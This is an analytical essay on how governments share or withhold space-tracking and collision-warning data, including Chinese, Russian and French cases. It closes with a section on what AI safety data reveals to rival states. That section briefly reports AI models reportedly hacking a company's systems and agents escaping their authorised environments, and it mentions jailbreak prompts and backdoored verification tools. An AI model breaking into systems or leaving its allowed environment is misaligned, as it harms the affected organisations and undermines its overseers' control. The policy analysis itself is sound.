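A warning about an unlisted object does not by itself reveal a spy satellite, because the object might instead be one of the thousands of analyst objects. But Space-Track now publishes orbits for the well-tracked analyst objects, which leaves fewer unlisted objects that a spy satellite could be mistaken for. A recipient with a telescope or radar could also check whether the object was manoeuvring.

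Neither Bird nor Space Command explains what an operator receives when the other object is classified. A news release from the NRO (2026) describes its compliance with debris rules and its work to make its satellites more manoeuvrable, but not how other operators learn that one of those satellites is approaching. The NRO could protect the secret most simply by moving its own satellite, since it can know both orbits. That would work as long as the other satellite stayed on its expected path.

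Automated services could also reveal classified satellites. A registered operator can submit a candidate path to TraCSS and generally learn within minutes which objects it would pass close to. If the catalogue behind the service included classified satellites, someone could submit invented paths until an unlisted object turned up. The user agreement forbids false data, and the Office of Space Commerce can close an account without notice, but someone patiently searching for satellites might be hard to distinguish from an operator carefully checking its plans. Removing classified satellites from the catalogue would prevent such searches, but then the service could not warn anyone about them.

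### The French radar and an offer of silence

The American catalogue long omitted sensitive US satellites but published the orbits of French reconnaissance and military communications satellites. France gained a means of objecting when it built GRAVES, a radar in eastern France that can locate satellites at altitudes of up to about 1,000 kilometres.

Choi's *French Say 'Non' to U.S. Disclosure of Secret Satellites* (2007) describes what French officials told reporters at the GRAVES radar site that June. In 16 months of operation, the radar had detected 20 to 30 low-orbit satellites missing from the American catalogue. With help from a German radar, the French could determine the satellites' size, orbits and transmission frequencies. SpaceNews reported that GRAVES had located some 2,000 objects, nearly all of them in the American catalogue, and that the French said comparing it with the US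 network was like comparing a small sailboat with an ocean liner.

When the French raised the discrepancy, an American colleague replied that if an object was not in the catalogue, it did not exist. A French official remarked that some of the non-existent objects had solar arrays. Colonel Yves Blin, the deputy head of the French joint staff's space division, said France would keep quiet about the American satellites if the United States stopped publishing the positions of sensitive French ones. He thought France did not yet have enough leverage to begin negotiating this deal, and wanted to gather more data first.

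The United States later hid the orbits of some allied satellites. Space-Track stopped issuing orbits for Israel's four Ofeq reconnaissance satellites on 31 January 2011, according to Milcom Monitoring Post's *USSTRATCOM ceases publication of Ofeq satellite elements* (2011). It kept publishing the orbit of a rocket stage from the most recent Ofeq launch. SatNews (2016), relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that the catalogue omitted military satellites of France, Germany, Japan and Israel. The French seem to have got what they wanted, although this does not prove that the radar was the reason.

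Russia's military satellites remained in the catalogue, and in June 2016 Russia also threatened to publish what the Americans kept secret. Viktor Shilin, who led the Russian delegation to the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, told Izvestia that Russia would release a catalogue that included American military satellites. SpaceWar's *Russia to Publish Catalog Disclosing US Military Satellites* reports that it would also cover other objects on which the Americans withheld data. Russia proposed a free public database, whereas France had offered to keep American satellites secret if the United States did the same for French ones.

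### What amateurs, companies and rivals can see

Amateur observers routinely track classified satellites from several countries, and they can publish the orbits without a government's permission. They use telescopes, binoculars and radio receivers, and compare notes online. They have recently tracked Starshield, a network of American spy satellites built by SpaceX. Scott Tilley, an amateur radio observer, detected signals from 170 of the 193 known Starshield satellites, according to Ars Technica's *US spy satellites built by SpaceX send signals in the "wrong direction"*. Tilley told NPR (2025) that other satellite operators should know about them. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell publishes tables of the satellites and their orbital history on Jonathan's Space Pages.

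Companies can track objects on a larger scale. LeoLabs, an American firm with its own radars, says it tracks nearly 25,000 objects in low orbits and 99.3 per cent of the US military's public catalogue. It also has a contract to supply its radar observations to the US government, the kind of raw data the military does not release from its own sensors.

Most of these firms are in the United States or allied countries and work closely with the US government, so they publish information only about Chinese and Russian satellites, as Ars Technica's *The military's squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert* explains. In principle, a Chinese company could publish the same kind of information about American satellites.

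Russia and China have their own professional surveillance networks. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer then at the Secure World Foundation, told Breaking Defense in 2019 that secrecy had not hidden the large American satellites from either country, partly because several of them emit powerful radio signals. ISON, a telescope network organised by the Russian Academy of Sciences, had supplied data on American inspection satellites whose orbits were still classified. Between 2016 and mid-2018, these satellites came within ten kilometres of five Russian ones. Ars Technica's *Three's a party* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Russia had joined the United States and China with a suspected inspector satellite in geostationary orbit.

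The Space Review points out, however, that Russia and China lack the worldwide coverage of the American and allied network. They may track a satellite in an elongated orbit well at its highest point, if that lies over their territory, but struggle to observe it at its lowest. Without good tracking throughout the orbit, they cannot calculate it as accurately.

Hiding a faint satellite can at least delay its discovery. *The Satellite Detection Edition*, from Why Is This Interesting?, describes a small Russian satellite nearly 10,000 times fainter than a typical one. It was missing from official lists for weeks until commercial trackers found it.

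Withholding the orbit of a large satellite does little to hide it from another space power if the orbit is stable. It probably hides the satellite better from a state or armed group with no sensors of its own, which is close to the concern that led the Americans to withhold orbits in 1999. Secrecy is also more useful for satellites that are faint or manoeuvre often, because observers have to keep finding them again.

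### What the Americans have released, and who objected

Officials began releasing precise warnings in 2010, after the Iridium–Cosmos collision. According to Bird, they reviewed some old restrictions and decided that withholding the data was riskier than sharing it. They also admitted to self-interest, since the United States depends so heavily on satellites that it might suffer most from another collision.

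A second opening came in October 2018, when General John Hyten, the head of US Strategic Command, ordered the release of orbits for objects that had been secret until then. U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM expands SSA data on Space-Track.org* (2018) gives the reasons as transparency, spaceflight safety and the coming transfer of the warning service to the Commerce Department. The military added 67 objects on 5 December. Foust's *US Air Force Releasing More Data on Orbits of Military Satellites* (2018) reports that military communications satellites were among them. The satellites that watch for missile launches were added later.

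By August 2019 the military said it had released data on more than 700 objects. T.S. Kelso, who runs the orbital data website CelesTrak, found published orbits for only about 200 of the 900 or so objects once marked "no elements available". Nearly 200 more had lost the label but still had no orbital data. That left about 500 awaiting release, 200 of which had already fallen out of orbit. The military may also have counted objects for which it had published only summary figures, such as the highest and lowest points of the orbit.

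The NRO was slow to accept the policy, even though its director had taken part in the talks that led to it. One defence source told Breaking Defense that people at the agency had begun "breathing into bags". Officials also stopped releasing past orbits and released only current ones. Past orbits show whether a satellite has been manoeuvring and is therefore still working, which helps an operator find out whether anyone can move it. The change only delayed observers, who could work this out by collecting the new data for some months.

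Some data stayed unpublished for practical reasons. Until September 2020, the military did not publish predicted conjunctions between pieces of debris because, Chiles explains, it lacked the capacity to screen and report them all.

The growth of commercial tracking has made it harder to defend the remaining restrictions. At a conference in 2023, Richard DalBello, then head of the Office of Space Commerce, compared the worry about tracking firms with an earlier alarm over commercial satellite photographs, which let anyone watch ships and troops. DalBello expected some restrictions at first but a trend towards openness, because the United States does not control everyone who can look. Barbara Golf, a Space Force adviser on the same panel, said more bluntly that commercial data was not classified and that "it does not matter that the DoD wishes it were".

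Recent changes have mostly helped allies and companies. In 2024 the Pentagon rewrote its classification rules for space. The head of the Space Force called this the most significant such change in twenty years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How DOD's Overhaul of Space Classification Will Help Operations, Industry, Allies*. The Pentagon wanted to lower the classification of some programmes so that allies and companies could see them, but *Pentagon moves to declassify some secret space programs and technologies* makes clear that the public would not. A programme called Orbital Watch gives satellite companies declassified briefings on threats, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports plans to add classified ones.

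### What Russia and China disclose

Russia discloses more through its scientists than through its military. ISON's catalogue is available on a public website run by the Vympel Corporation. A civil monitoring centre has operated since 2016 under contract to the Russian space agency. It uses ISON's observations to warn of conjunctions and re-entries, and also serves national security. The agency plans a wider sharing system called Milky Way, probably starting with the BRICS group of countries. The Secure World Foundation's 2024 survey does not mention the official public database that Shilin promised in 2016.

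Less is known about China's network. The country's civil space agency has had a debris monitoring centre since 2015, partly to protect Chinese satellites from collisions. The Purple Mountain Observatory runs the network's main telescopes at seven known locations. The army operates most of the radars and reveals little about them. Its Base 37 unit is responsible for improving China's own catalogue and identifying foreign satellites. The foundation lists no Chinese counterpart to the Vympel website.

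Both countries can therefore use a public American catalogue that is far more complete than anything the United States can get from them. The catalogue also lists many of the two countries' military satellites, so the United States is publishing some of its rivals' secrets along with the safety data.

### What secrecy costs

Bird describes an operator who moved a satellite based on the rough public data. When the military checked the encounter against its precise catalogue, it found that the approach was not close enough for an emergency warning, so the move had wasted fuel. In May 2010 the military began adding error estimates to its warnings. Within two weeks one operator reported that it had avoided two manoeuvres because of them.

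Keeping a satellite's orbit secret can also hide collision risks from other operators. In 2009 the American missile-warning satellite DSP 23, which had stopped responding to its controllers, drifted through geostationary orbit and came close to commercial satellites. The US government published no data on it, and amateur observers and ISON were the first to reveal the drift.

The everyday risk is smaller, because the military screens operators' satellites against objects it does not publish. But a tracking service in another country has to find those objects itself, and an operator that notices such an object has nobody to contact about it. Secrecy also weakens trust in the warnings operators do receive. Weeden complained in 2019 of unexplained gaps of a day or two in the public data, and thought the US military had much more to do if it wanted the world to rely on it.

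Despite these costs, it is reasonable to protect raw measurements and sensor limits. An operator can avoid a collision without them, and a rival could use them to plan a missile attack. Secrecy is harder to justify for covariances because operators need them, but sending them only to the operator concerned seems a fair compromise. Secrecy is hardest to justify for large satellites that amateurs already track. One of the guidelines that the Office of Space Commerce cites in support of its policy, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, recommends that operators disclose before launch anything that others could discover afterwards.

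## How warnings reach China and Russia, and what comes back

On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, nearly 800 kilometres above Siberia. The US military tracked both satellites but gave no warning. In January 2009, according to Bird, it was checking fewer than 200 of about 1,100 working satellites for close approaches, choosing those that mattered most to the Pentagon. By September 2010 it had hired more analysts, bought more computing power and begun checking all working satellites.

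The analysts were now finding dangers to satellites, including Chinese and Russian ones, whose owners had no arrangement with the United States. It was unclear whether the law allowed the military to warn those owners.

### The law behind the warnings

In October 2009, Congress rewrote section 2274 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Space situational awareness services and information*, which lets the Secretary of Defense give tracking services to foreign governments and companies if this is consistent with national security. The recipient must first sign an agreement to pay any charge and not to pass the data on without permission. In 2010 the military charged nothing and had signed with sixteen partners, but it did not yet have authority to sign with other governments.

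Strategic Command, which then ran the service, got round this by using its authority to warn any operator in an emergency. With its lawyers' help, it defined an emergency in low orbit as a predicted approach, within the next 72 hours, of less than one kilometre overall and less than 200 metres in height. For higher orbits, the limit was five kilometres. The statute contains no exception for emergencies, and Bird does not explain the lawyers' reasoning.

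The law permits warnings but does not require them. Since January 2024 the Secretary may provide services only as far as national security requires, a stricter test than before. A warning that protects American satellites from debris should meet that test fairly easily, but a future Secretary could decide otherwise, and no treaty would prevent that.

The law also bars lawsuits over the service, even over help the military gave outside the law's terms. An operator that lost a satellite after a late or mistaken warning could not sue. But a government that receives emergency warnings without signing anything has not promised not to share the data.

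### Why the Americans warn their rivals

In 2016 General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, gave reporters, including one from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the main reason for the warnings. He said that every collision makes the environment significantly worse and another collision more likely. In 2024 American operators were still dealing with fragments of Fengyun-1C, a satellite China destroyed in a 2007 weapon test. Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024) put their number at 3,500. An accident involving a Chinese satellite could leave a similar cloud. The military already screens every working satellite, so giving a warning requires little more than sending an email and accepting whatever it reveals.

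American officers also want a working contact with China. When Hyten announced a new arrangement with China in 2014, Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation told Defense News that the Americans had grown familiar with Russian habits in space but not with Chinese ones, which raised the risk of misperceptions and mistakes. Ten years later, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that the United States had ways to communicate with the Soviet Union during the Cold War that built confidence, and that it should find a way to share safety information with China.

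### From the embassy to an email address

In 2010 the military emailed most operators directly, but a handful of governments, which Bird does not name, had asked for warnings to go through diplomats. The State Department sent these warnings to the US embassy in the country concerned, and the embassy passed them to the host government, which had to find the right agency. These steps used up part of the 72 hours. By 2014, according to Defense News, Russia and China were the notable exceptions to direct delivery, and Hyten said the process sometimes took too long.

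That year Chinese officials asked to receive the warnings directly from the American military. Hyten announced the request on 5 December and stressed that China would get the same data as before, with only the address and delivery time changing. The United States later told the UN that it had been giving China safety information since November 2014. Diplomats had carried warnings to Beijing before then, so the date presumably marks the start of direct delivery.

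The United States continued to send Russia warnings by the slow route. In 2024 Whiting said the United States still regularly warned both China and Russia, but reports of his remarks do not describe how the warnings reached Moscow. The United States and Russia work closely on the International Space Station. When an object threatens the station, mission controllers in Houston and Moscow decide together what to do.

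Warnings to China now go by email to the Beijing Institute of Telecommunications and Tracking Technology (BITTT), as Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026) explains. BITTT is China's official contact for space safety and a research unit of the Chinese army's aerospace force. The emails contain information similar to what American companies receive, but it is unclear whether they include covariances. If they do, the Americans are regularly sending BITTT evidence of how accurate their tracking is.

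### The dispute over the Chinese space station

China complained to the UN in December 2021 that its Tiangong space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid Starlink satellites. It did so in a note verbale, an unsigned diplomatic note, and The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes the details. Starlink-1095 spent about a year at around 555 kilometres, then descended to about 382 kilometres between mid-May and late June 2021. The station moved out of its way on 1 July. On 21 October the station avoided Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously. China wrote that it found the error in that satellite's predicted orbit hard to judge because it did not know the satellite's manoeuvre strategy.

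The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell checked the account against public orbital data, known as two-line elements, and confirmed both encounters. He calculated that each satellite would have passed within about a kilometre of the station if the station had not manoeuvred, though these data are not precise enough to confirm a distance that small. In July the Starlink satellite also appears to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre at around the same time as the station, apparently without either operator telling the other.

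The American reply, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (United Nations, 2022), states that Space Command had not estimated a high probability of collision in either case. Neither encounter met the emergency criteria, so the command sent no emergency notice. If the risk had been high, it would have alerted China's designated contact. The Americans also knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American organization before the complaint.

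China's reply appears in its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2022* (2022). Zhao said China had gone to the UN because Article V of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to report dangers to astronauts. He said the Starlink satellites had been manoeuvring with unknown intentions while the crew faced "real and urgent safety threats". He accused the United States of using its threshold to shift responsibility, and said it was in no position to set one unilaterally. Article IX requires states to have due regard for one another's interests. Zhao added that China was ready to establish a long-term channel and hoped the Americans would take concrete measures to prevent a repeat.

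Independent experts agreed with part of this. Weeden told Breaking Defense that no single operator could decide what counts as close, because commercial operators already use different thresholds. The outlet's *US awaits answers after China cries foul over purported sat threat* (2022) adds that the United States had no national rule on when its own operators must move their satellites.

The two accounts of the danger may both be true. NASA watches an imaginary box around the International Space Station, 50 kilometres long, 50 wide and 4 deep, and The Space Review asks why a pass within one kilometre prompted no American warning. But the military does not use NASA's box for its emergency notices, and a Space Command spokesperson said it had no separate criteria for crewed craft. A satellite due to pass 800 metres from the station, with a height difference of 400 metres, would be well inside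 NASA's box but would not have met the 2010 emergency criteria. The present criteria also depend on the collision probability, so a pass at that distance might or might not meet them.

The disagreement over emails is harder to resolve because neither government gave dates or addresses. Zhao said that Chinese authorities tried to email the American side several times after the encounters and received no reply. The State Department told Breaking Defense that it had no record of any attempt "at any time". An email to the wrong office could explain both statements. Information may also have gone missing on the American side. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese station and informed the State Department, but did not know what happened after that.

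In Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China’s sensibility* (2021), some Chinese experts suspected a hostile motive and did not rule out that SpaceX was testing China's capability and awareness in space. No public evidence supports this, but the worry is not absurd, because dodging a satellite reveals that a station's controllers saw it coming, how early they saw it, and how close they would let it get.

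In February 2022 China began publishing the station's two-line elements daily. The State Department welcomed this as a first step but asked for the fuller data that NASA provides about the International Space Station. The daily elements revealed little new, since McDowell had already used public elements to reconstruct the station's movements. The dispute had been about where each side intended to go next, which such coarse data does not include.

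### Which message was the first

Officials have announced a Chinese "first" more than once. In April 2024 Whiting said that China had approached the United States twice in the previous six months about space safety. Breaking Defense's *China has reached out to US on orbital safety* (2024) and Defense One both reported the remark. The two militaries had resumed talks at the end of 2023, after China broke them off over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. Whiting gave no further details of the approaches, according to ATW's *Space Command Boss Wants Military-To-Military Communications With China*, so they may not have been collision warnings.

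On 1 October 2025 the China National Space Administration (CNSA), the country's civil space agency, emailed NASA about a possible collision between their satellites. It recommended that NASA's satellite stay on course while the Chinese one moved. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney the next day that this had never happened before. *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) reports that Drew called it the first two-way communication between the two public space operators.

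Companies had been in touch too. At the same conference Darren McKnight of the tracking company LeoLabs said that a Chinese constellation had contacted OneWeb, a Western internet-satellite operator, about where its satellites were going, and that SpaceX had also heard from one. The contacts and requests are compatible once one separates the channels:

| When | Who contacted whom | Subject |
|---|---|---|
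| 2014 | Chinese officials to the US military | A request to receive warnings directly |
| 2021, by China's account | Chinese authorities to "the US side" | The Starlink encounters, in emails of which the United States has no record |
| About October 2023 to April 2024 | China to US Space Command | Two unspecified matters of space safety |
| By September 2025 | Chinese constellations to OneWeb and SpaceX | Coordination between companies |
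| 1 October 2025 | CNSA to NASA | A predicted conjunction, with an offer to move |

The 2025 email was therefore the first known case in which the Chinese civil agency raised a conjunction with its American counterpart, though there had been at least one earlier Chinese message to the United States about safety in orbit.

Drew took the messages from the agency and the companies as a sign that someone in China had given permission to coordinate. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* offers two explanations. China may sincerely have become more interested in keeping space usable, or it may simply have more to lose. Two planned Chinese constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, would have 13,000 and 15,000 satellites.

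The email may also have revealed how well China can track satellites. In *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, Space.com infers that Chinese tracking is now good enough to identify conjunctions. That is plausible, but the Chinese could instead have learned of the encounter from an American warning and checked it against their own satellite's planned path. The email would then reveal more about their willingness to cooperate than about their sensors.

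In 2025 American government agencies agreed on guidelines that made BITTT the main channel to China, so that the Chinese would no longer hear from several American offices at once. In August the agencies advised American companies on when and how to contact the institute, both after a military warning and when a company wanted to discuss precautions. By February 2026 American officials and companies said that over the previous year Beijing had begun to reach out about possible collisions.

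Relations since then have been mixed. Military officers from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reported the Chinese defence ministry's call for more communication. A month later, an American military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*.

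### Why NASA and its counterpart rarely talked

The military sends its warnings under section 2274, but NASA works under a stricter law. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress passed in 2011, restricts bilateral work with China by NASA and two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council. According to Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities*, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must certify that the work will not give China technical information that matters to national or economic security, and that no participant has been involved in human rights violations. Congress and the FBI must also receive thirty days' notice.

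A thirty-day wait is reasonable for a joint science project, but an operator may have only three days to deal with a conjunction. NASA still sent notes about conjunctions despite the law. Drew said that for political and legal reasons communication had been "extremely crude" and relied on emails and dropboxes. NASA usually asked the Chinese not to move their satellite while it moved its own. Often nobody replied, and NASA could not tell whether anyone had received the note.

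The Space Review reports that a Chinese satellite once moved even though NASA had asked China to keep it still. Werner quotes Drew as saying that both sides once manoeuvred at the same time and "fortunately we missed". These are probably two accounts of the same event.

The foundation finds little evidence that the amendment has changed Chinese policy. It argues that the amendment has given Chinese officials an excuse to blame the United States when others criticise China's secrecy. It wants Congress to let NASA share more data on debris and work with China on crew safety. But the amendment does not explain all of the silence. It never applied to the military channel, where replies were also rare, and two sets of government talks on space safety and security that began under President Obama lapsed under later presidents.

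Peng Zhang, a manager at the satellite company GalaxySpace, told the Sydney conference that Chinese operators know whom to contact about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. Peng suggested a code of conduct, while the American companies on the panel mainly wanted working contact details. Ian Christensen of the Secure World Foundation has found that people in the Chinese space sector feel a stronger need for a government policy that lets them engage directly. China's government has tended to take such matters to the UN, while the Americans prefer to settle them between the two countries.

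### How often anyone answers

No government has published a count of warnings and replies. A Space Command spokesperson told Breaking Defense that BITTT had rarely, if ever, responded in the past. Whiting said only that the command did not always hear back. Both accounts come from Space Command, which sent the warnings. Even less is public about Russia's replies.

Whether a missing reply matters depends on what the satellite might hit. If a Chinese satellite is about to pass close to a piece of debris, its operator can use the warning to move the satellite without replying, and the American network may notice the new orbit afterwards. If the other object is a working American satellite, silence can lead to the kind of simultaneous manoeuvre that Drew described.

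China has also sent back a different kind of information from what the Americans send. Space Command bases its warnings on observations of both objects, while the CNSA email, as far as Drew described it, contained a recommendation and a promise to move. That contribution is no less valuable, since no radar can supply it, and an operator can announce a single manoeuvre without revealing anything about its own sensors. SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026) reported in October that SpaceX now regarded other operators' unshared paths as the main danger in low orbits, much the same complaint that China had made about SpaceX five years earlier.

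These contacts remain so few compared with the satellite traffic that NASA celebrated a single email. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or roughly 970 a day.

### What a one-way warning is worth

An unanswered warning still benefits the sender if the recipient acts on it, but nobody can say how many collisions the American warnings to China and Russia have prevented. The governments have not published how many warnings the United States sent, how many led to a manoeuvre, or whether the operators would have moved anyway based on their own tracking.

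Even complete records would give only an estimate. Each manoeuvre lowers the collision probability from some value p to a smaller value q, so N manoeuvres prevent, on average,

N × (p − q)

collisions. Suppose Chinese operators had moved their satellites 100 times because of American warnings, each time at a probability of 10⁻⁴, and cut it to the 3 × 10⁻⁶ that NASA recommends. Then

100 × (0.0001 − 0.000003) ≈ 0.01

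The chance that the hundred warnings prevented even one collision is about one in a hundred. A few warnings of much more dangerous encounters would raise that figure considerably. If just one of the hundred encounters had started with a one-in-ten chance of collision, it would add ten times as much to the figure as all the others together.

Sending warnings can be justified even if the expected benefit is small, because a warning takes little effort and a collision can leave debris in orbit for decades. The diplomatic benefit is harder to assess. The Americans sent warnings for years before China began to make contact, so persistence may have helped, and the direct route of 2014 at least gave each side a way to contact the other. But the improvement also coincided with renewed military talks, clearer American guidelines and China's own plans for large constellations, and the public record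 is not enough to separate these causes.

### Whether to believe a rival's warning

A Chinese operator has some reason to believe an American warning. The United States would suffer from the debris of a collision too, and a state with its own radars and telescopes can check the other object's reported position. If warnings regularly proved false, the recipient would notice and stop acting on them. A sender could still exploit the trust it had built up, for example by sending one false alarm to make a satellite waste fuel or leave its position at an important moment. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States has done this.

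A rival's silence is harder to trust. In its reply to the UN, the United States in effect asked China to accept that no warning meant no serious danger. With a crew aboard its station, China would have to trust the United States' measurements, its forecast of the Starlink satellites' movements and its choice of threshold. China's refusal to accept the threshold is understandable, even if its account of the emails is incomplete. Victoria Samson, also of the Secure World Foundation, suggested to Breaking Defense (2022) that states agree on a baseline risk, perhaps for crewed craft, above which they would always share information. Each state could still act earlier, but silence would be easier to interpret.

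China could also have looked up more data itself. In its note, the United States pointed out that Chinese authorities could open a free Space-Track account, as other operators do. In February 2022 the State Department was still urging China to register and maintain an account, and Space Command said China had not asked to sign an agreement. With an account, China would have depended less on emergency notices, but it would still have relied on American data.

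None of these arrangements helps when an operator deliberately flies a satellite close to another. On 17 October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, an American-registered radar satellite with ties to the Ukrainian war effort. An image shows the two just over a kilometre apart, and Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that the gap may have shrunk to a few hundred metres. ICEYE had not consented to the approach, and Livingstone's *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026) reports that Washington accused Moscow of moving the satellite there deliberately. A warning could alert ICEYE's controllers to the Russian satellite, but they could not safely assume that it would stay on course while they moved theirs away.

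## What AI safety data reveals about capability

A government that shares AI safety data may reveal what its companies' models can do, where their defences fail and, occasionally, part of how they are made. Such data describes the sender's own products more often than warnings about space debris do. An American debris warning may show how good American radars are, but it contains nothing that would help China build a satellite.

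### What a rival can learn from each kind of data

A rival would like to know whether a model has a certain capability, how strong the capability is, and how to elicit it. Eliciting a capability means getting a model to show the best it can do, for example through better instructions or tools. A rival would also like to know where the safeguards are weak and how to build such a model itself. Different kinds of safety data give away different parts of this:

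| Safety data | That a capability exists | How strong it is | How to elicit it | Where safeguards are weak | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Often | Roughly | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Full incident report | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| Evaluation result | Yes | Yes | No | If the test covers safeguards | No |
| Evaluation method | Sometimes | No | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
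| Protective method | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |

These are rough judgements, and the amount of detail can matter more than the kind of data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. From that fact alone, foreign governments could learn that American models could break into a real company's systems without their developer intending it. The following month, OpenAI wrote in a report that it could have reacted sooner. That detail also gave rivals a hint about how well the company was watching its models.

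Evaluation results reveal capability most directly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful hacking capabilities. The announcement was a safety measure, but if a company has published what its thresholds mean, anyone can look up roughly what a model that crosses one can do.

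The way testers obtained a score might help a rival improve its own models, even though the score itself does not. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks. A rival that learns such a technique can use it immediately. If the sender leaves the technique out, the recipient cannot tell whether the score is close to the model's limit or the testers stopped too early. A developer that wants the dangerous capability can also use the test itself to measure its progress.

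Information about weak safeguards carries a different risk. If a report quotes the exact request that got past a model's filters, the recipient can try it on every copy of the model that still has the flaw. The report is still worth sending because the recipient's own models may have the same flaw. The sender can avoid much of the risk by repairing its own model first.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest separating the standard for protective methods from their implementation. A developer has to keep secret how it guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Rival states could still agree on what counts as adequate protection and how an outsider might confirm it without seeing the weights.

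### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical AI safety for the risks of cooperation between rivals, such as helping a rival catch up. They judged verification mechanisms and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification mechanisms are ways of confirming a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The paper rates them favourably because they mostly confirm what someone has already claimed. A method for measuring computing power does little to make a model more capable. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems, and a partner could plant a backdoor in the verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. To guard against backdoors, the paper proposes developing the tools in public and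 paying outsiders to find flaws.

Cooperation on protocols (written procedures and standards) requires little disclosure because it mostly means writing down what all the parties already know. Protocols include standards for AI incidents, covering a common definition, the severity at which reporting becomes compulsory, and who should receive which details. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

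Infrastructure covers shared computing clusters and software for safety research. A partner could tamper with it or, because much of it is general-purpose, use it to build the dangerous systems that the research was supposed to prevent. But according to the paper, each side can also see what the other is doing on a shared system, so a rival would find it harder to gain a decisive lead there unnoticed.

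Evaluations raise the problem of elicitation. Some also require secret knowledge. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, has to draw on knowledge of how to attack one. Joint testing may give a partner privileged access to the models. According to the paper, tests for false or biased content and basic research into what makes a test reliable are much less concerning.

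The paper bases its ranking on reasoning about each area and doesn't measure the risks or benefits. The risk varies so much within each area that the subject and level of detail seem a better guide to it than the area's name. For example, a test for biased answers is probably safer to share than a detailed inspection of a data centre, even though the paper ranks evaluations below verification.

The paper also covers joint research, which is different from sending a warning. Incident standards fall in one of the easier areas, but a standard only sets out what a report should contain. Two governments can agree on every field without revealing anything about their models, and information starts to leak only when one of them fills in a report.

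### How much a single alert gives away

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain laboratory has a model able to break into well-defended networks on its own. Then the laboratory's government sends an alert about a hacking incident. The rival reckons that such an alert is four times likelier if the laboratory has the capability than if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

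odds after = odds before × P(alert | capability)/P(alert | no capability)

The odds before the alert are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by four gives 1.71, and converting back to a probability gives

1.71/(1 + 1.71) ≈ 0.63

If an alert is four times as likely when the sender has the capability as when it doesn't, receiving one raises the rival's estimate that the sender has it from 30 to 63 per cent, even if the message contains no technical details. To reduce the leakage, the sender has to make the alert almost as likely without the capability as with it.

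Suppose the chance of an alert in any three months is 40 per cent if the laboratory has the capability and 10 per cent if it does not. These figures assume that officials decide case by case and mostly send alerts when something alarming has happened. The two governments might instead agree on a fixed rule to report every case in which an AI agent leaves its authorised environment, however harmless. Both clumsy and dangerous agents do this, so the chance of an alert might rise to 80 per cent with the capability and 60 per cent without it.

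Broad categories reveal less because they group the revealing event with others. For example, officials might still decide case by case but describe the event only as a "serious cyber incident", a label that also covers break-ins by human hackers. If such a break-in has an independent 30 per cent chance in the same three months, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58 per cent with the capability and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37 per cent without it.

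| Arrangement | Chance of an alert with the capability | Chance without it | Rival's estimate after an alert | Rival's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide case by case | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| Fixed rule for every escape | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Broad category | 58% | 37% | 40% | 22% |

Both measures make an alert much less revealing, but both have drawbacks. Under the fixed rule, the rival should expect an alert in about two quarters out of three, given its initial estimate, compared with one in five before. Most of the extra alerts will be trivial, and officials who receive a stream of them may miss a serious one. The rule also makes silence more informative, because a laboratory with highly capable agents would rarely get through three months without an escape. With the broad category, the recipient does not know what to look for, and someone defending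 a network would respond differently to a stolen password than to an autonomous agent.

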